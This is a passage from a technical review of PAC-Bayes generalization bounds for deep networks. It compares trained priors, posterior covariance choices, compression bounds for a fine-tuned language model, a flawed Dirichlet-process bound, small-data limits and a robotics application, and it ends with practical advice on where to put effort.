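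Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues argue that their method wastes no data because the posterior learns from every example, including those that certify it, whereas a test set has to stay out of training. In some runs the posterior did improve on the prior. For the nine-layer network with half the data, training on the λ bound reduced the test error from 25.2% to 23.1%. But the certificate for that posterior was 37.3%, while a test-set bound on the prior alone would have been about 25.9%. In all six cases they tested on CIFAR-10 (three networks with two data splits each), a test-set bound on the prior would have been lower than the best PAC-Bayes certificate, assuming that the prior's error on the certifying images was close to its test error. In these experiments, the KL that the posterior added to the bound outweighed the benefit of learning from the certifying data.

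With a KL term this small, a better-shaped posterior can tighten the bound only slightly by reducing it further. Removing the term entirely would lower the corrected certificate from 17.1% to 16.8% in the last row of the table, and from 2.9% to 2.4% for the MNIST network. A richer posterior could instead increase the KL to reduce the training error, but a given reduction now offsets a much smaller increase. For the 15-layer network, reducing the training error by one percentage point offsets only about 17 nats of added KL, compared with 900 in the worked example.

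Covariance structure may be more useful in the prior than in the posterior. The data that train the prior's mean can also supply its covariance, as in the Kronecker-structured priors of Schnaus and colleagues. If the prior is wide along flat directions, the posterior's mean can move along them without adding much to the KL term or changing the predictions.

Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, train the prior and posterior together on the same data instead of splitting it. Their bound doesn't require a bounded loss, but it does need a constant K, which may depend on the prior, that limits how far a network's training loss can fall below its true loss. They aim for accuracy and report test accuracy close to that of ordinary training with carefully tuned regularisation. They can estimate K from the training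 data, but a certificate would also have to allow for the error in that estimate.

### Compression bounds for language models

In a compression bound, Q puts all its probability on a single network, so the predictor is deterministic and the posterior has no shape to choose. The KL term stays finite because the prior is discrete and favours networks with short descriptions. If a code fixed in advance describes the network in C bits, the KL term is at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C nats, or roughly 0.69 nats per bit.

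Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this idea to Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Only the change from the pre-trained model needs a description, and they shortened that description in three steps:

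1. Train a "teacher" with an ordinary low-rank adapter and no limit on description length.
2. Train a "student" to imitate the teacher on the student's own answers. The student's adapter is a combination of fixed random matrices, so only the few coefficients of that combination need training.
3. Round each coefficient to one of five levels, which takes 2.3 bits.

The bound does not depend on how training found the student, so the teacher's size does not matter.

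Language models also choose their words at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights. Zhu and colleagues rewrote this choice using the Gumbel-max trick, which adds independent random noise to each candidate token's score and picks the highest. The noise has the same distribution whatever the weights are, so one can treat it as part of the data. For m prompts with k sampled answers each, the true accuracy R and measured accuracy R̂ then satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

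$$R\ge\hat R-\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt k}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Tests of the method covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. Some of the gain over the original model may come from learning the required answer format. The general-knowledge checker, for example, accepts only answers inside a particular marker.

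For tasks other than database queries, the description length lowers the guarantee by 7 to 8 points. With about 440,000 to 500,000 prompts per task, this implies a description of roughly 6,000 to 9,000 bits, or around a kilobyte. In nats, that is about as large as the KL term for Dziugaite and Roy's digit classifier. The bound is tighter mainly because it divides this term by about eight times as many examples.

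Using a smaller base model did not make up for a longer description. With a standard rank-1 adapter on a 2-billion-parameter model, the guaranteed accuracy was below the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. The same type of adapter gave vacuous bounds on the 4-billion-parameter model.

As a practical guarantee, the compression bound has the same weakness as a trained prior. Holding out 4,096 prompts, less than 1% of the data for any of the tasks, would guarantee an accuracy within 1.9 points of the measured one at the same 95% confidence, and would also work for the more accurate teacher. The compression bound is more valuable as an explanation, because it shows that a kilobyte of changes can hold most of what the model learned in fine-tuning. Both guarantees apply only to new prompts from the same distribution. Like any bound for a fine-tuned model, the compression bound also requires that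 the prompts were not in the pre-training data.

### A proposal to leave weight space

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) proposes a bound whose complexity term does not depend on the network. Its prior over data distributions is a Dirichlet process. Training a network on a distribution drawn from this process defines a prior over weights. Updating the Dirichlet process with the training data gives the posterior over weights in the same way.

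Vashishtha correctly uses the data-processing inequality to bound the KL divergence between the two weight distributions by the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes. He then divides the data space into cells and computes the divergence in closed form from the number of examples in each cell. But grouping data into cells is also processing, so the result is a *lower* bound on the divergence between the Dirichlet processes, and the theorem needs an upper bound. He acknowledges in the limitations section that the full divergence is the supremum over all ways of dividing the space. With a continuous base distribution, that supremum is infinite, because every draw from the posterior puts positive probability on the exact training examples, while a draw from the prior almost surely puts none there.

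A simple case shows that the theorem is false. The theorem allows any division into cells, including a single cell that contains everything, for which the divergence is zero. With 60,000 training images and 95% confidence, it would then guarantee an error of at most 0.9% for a network that had memorised random labels, although the network's true error on ten classes is 90%.

Vashishtha reports certificates between 8.8% and 16.1% for six MNIST networks with up to 4.2 million parameters. Each certificate equals the training error plus 8.7 percentage points. The test errors are below the certificates, but the test error of any network that generalises well would be below its training error plus almost any generous margin. The October proposal therefore provides no valid alternative to a bound on the weights.

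### Little data and the limits of the inequality

*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* shows a limit on how much a better PAC-Bayes inequality could help. It studies a general theorem that includes the kl bound, Catoni's bound and many others as special cases. The theorem compares training error and true error through a convex function, which the analyst may choose before seeing the data. The paper proves that no choice gives a tighter bound, on average over datasets, than inverting the kl bound with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ). Whether that expression is itself a valid bound remains an open problem.

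With 60,000 examples, the difference is about 6 nats, and removing it would lower the 22.3% in the worked example by only 0.01 percentage points. The difference matters with 30 examples, where a training error of 5%, a KL term of 2 nats and 90% confidence give a kl bound of 31.9% and a limit of 24.9%.

The paper also compared PAC-Bayes with test-set bounds on artificial classification tasks of 30 or 60 examples with one input variable. A neural network trained on 80,000 such tasks chose the prior and a full-covariance Gaussian posterior for each new task. The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than the Chernoff test-set bound but looser than the exact binomial test-set bound, which is tighter than the Chernoff bound when there are few test examples. For example, with one mistake on 18 test examples and 90% confidence, the binomial bound is 19.9% and the Chernoff bound is 24.4%.

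Even a full covariance and a prior tuned to the type of task did not give the tightest guarantee. But when the PAC-Bayes method used 40% of the data for its prior and the test-set method used 40% for training, the test-set predictor's actual error rate was about twice as high. With so few examples, one may have to choose between the more accurate predictor and the tighter guarantee.

Robotics has a similar shortage of data. *PAC-DP* (July 2026) trains robot policies on as few as 20 demonstrations and still uses a factorised Gaussian for both prior and posterior. Its training objective multiplies the KL term by a factor between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and the robot uses the posterior's mean. The paper reports success rates but no risk certificate. On its hardest task, tool hanging, success rose from 40% with ordinary training to 74% with PAC-DP. In later tests on that task, extending the noise to the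 layers that process the robot's observations reduced success from as much as 86% to at most 28%. The choice of which weights receive noise therefore mattered a great deal here, but correlations between the weights remain untested.

### Where to put the effort

With a data-free prior, the first step is to adjust the balance between the loss and the KL term by rescaling the surrogate loss to match the classification error, then trying several multipliers on the KL term. The second is to try an architecture that suits the data, such as a convolutional network for images. If the certificate is still many points above the training error, the next step is to check how much of the KL term comes from the shift in means. A richer posterior can help most when the rest of the KL term is large, and a sensible one to try then has variances and axes calculated from the curvature.

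When there is enough data to train the prior separately, the first step is to compare the PAC-Bayes certificate with a test-set bound on the prior's mean network. If the test-set bound is lower, a richer posterior is unlikely to bring the certificate below it, because so little of the certificate comes from the KL term. PAC-Bayes is worth using if the posterior predicts clearly better than the prior and its certificate stays competitive. In that case, a reasonable next step is to try shaping the prior's covariance with the data that trained its mean.

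For fine-tuning, a few thousand held-out examples usually give the best practical guarantee. If every example has to go into training, or the aim is to explain why fine-tuning generalises, one can restrict the update to a few thousand numbers. Compressing those numbers is the tested option. A Gaussian posterior over them is a plausible alternative, though Zhu and colleagues did not test it. This is one of the few cases in which a full covariance is practical for a large model, because a covariance matrix for 3,000 numbers has only about 4.5 million distinct entries. Rounding to five levels adds at most 1.6 nats per number to the bound's complexity term, whereas a Gaussian adds almost nothing for a number that does not have to be precise. The Gaussian would help only if the model tolerates noise in those numbers.
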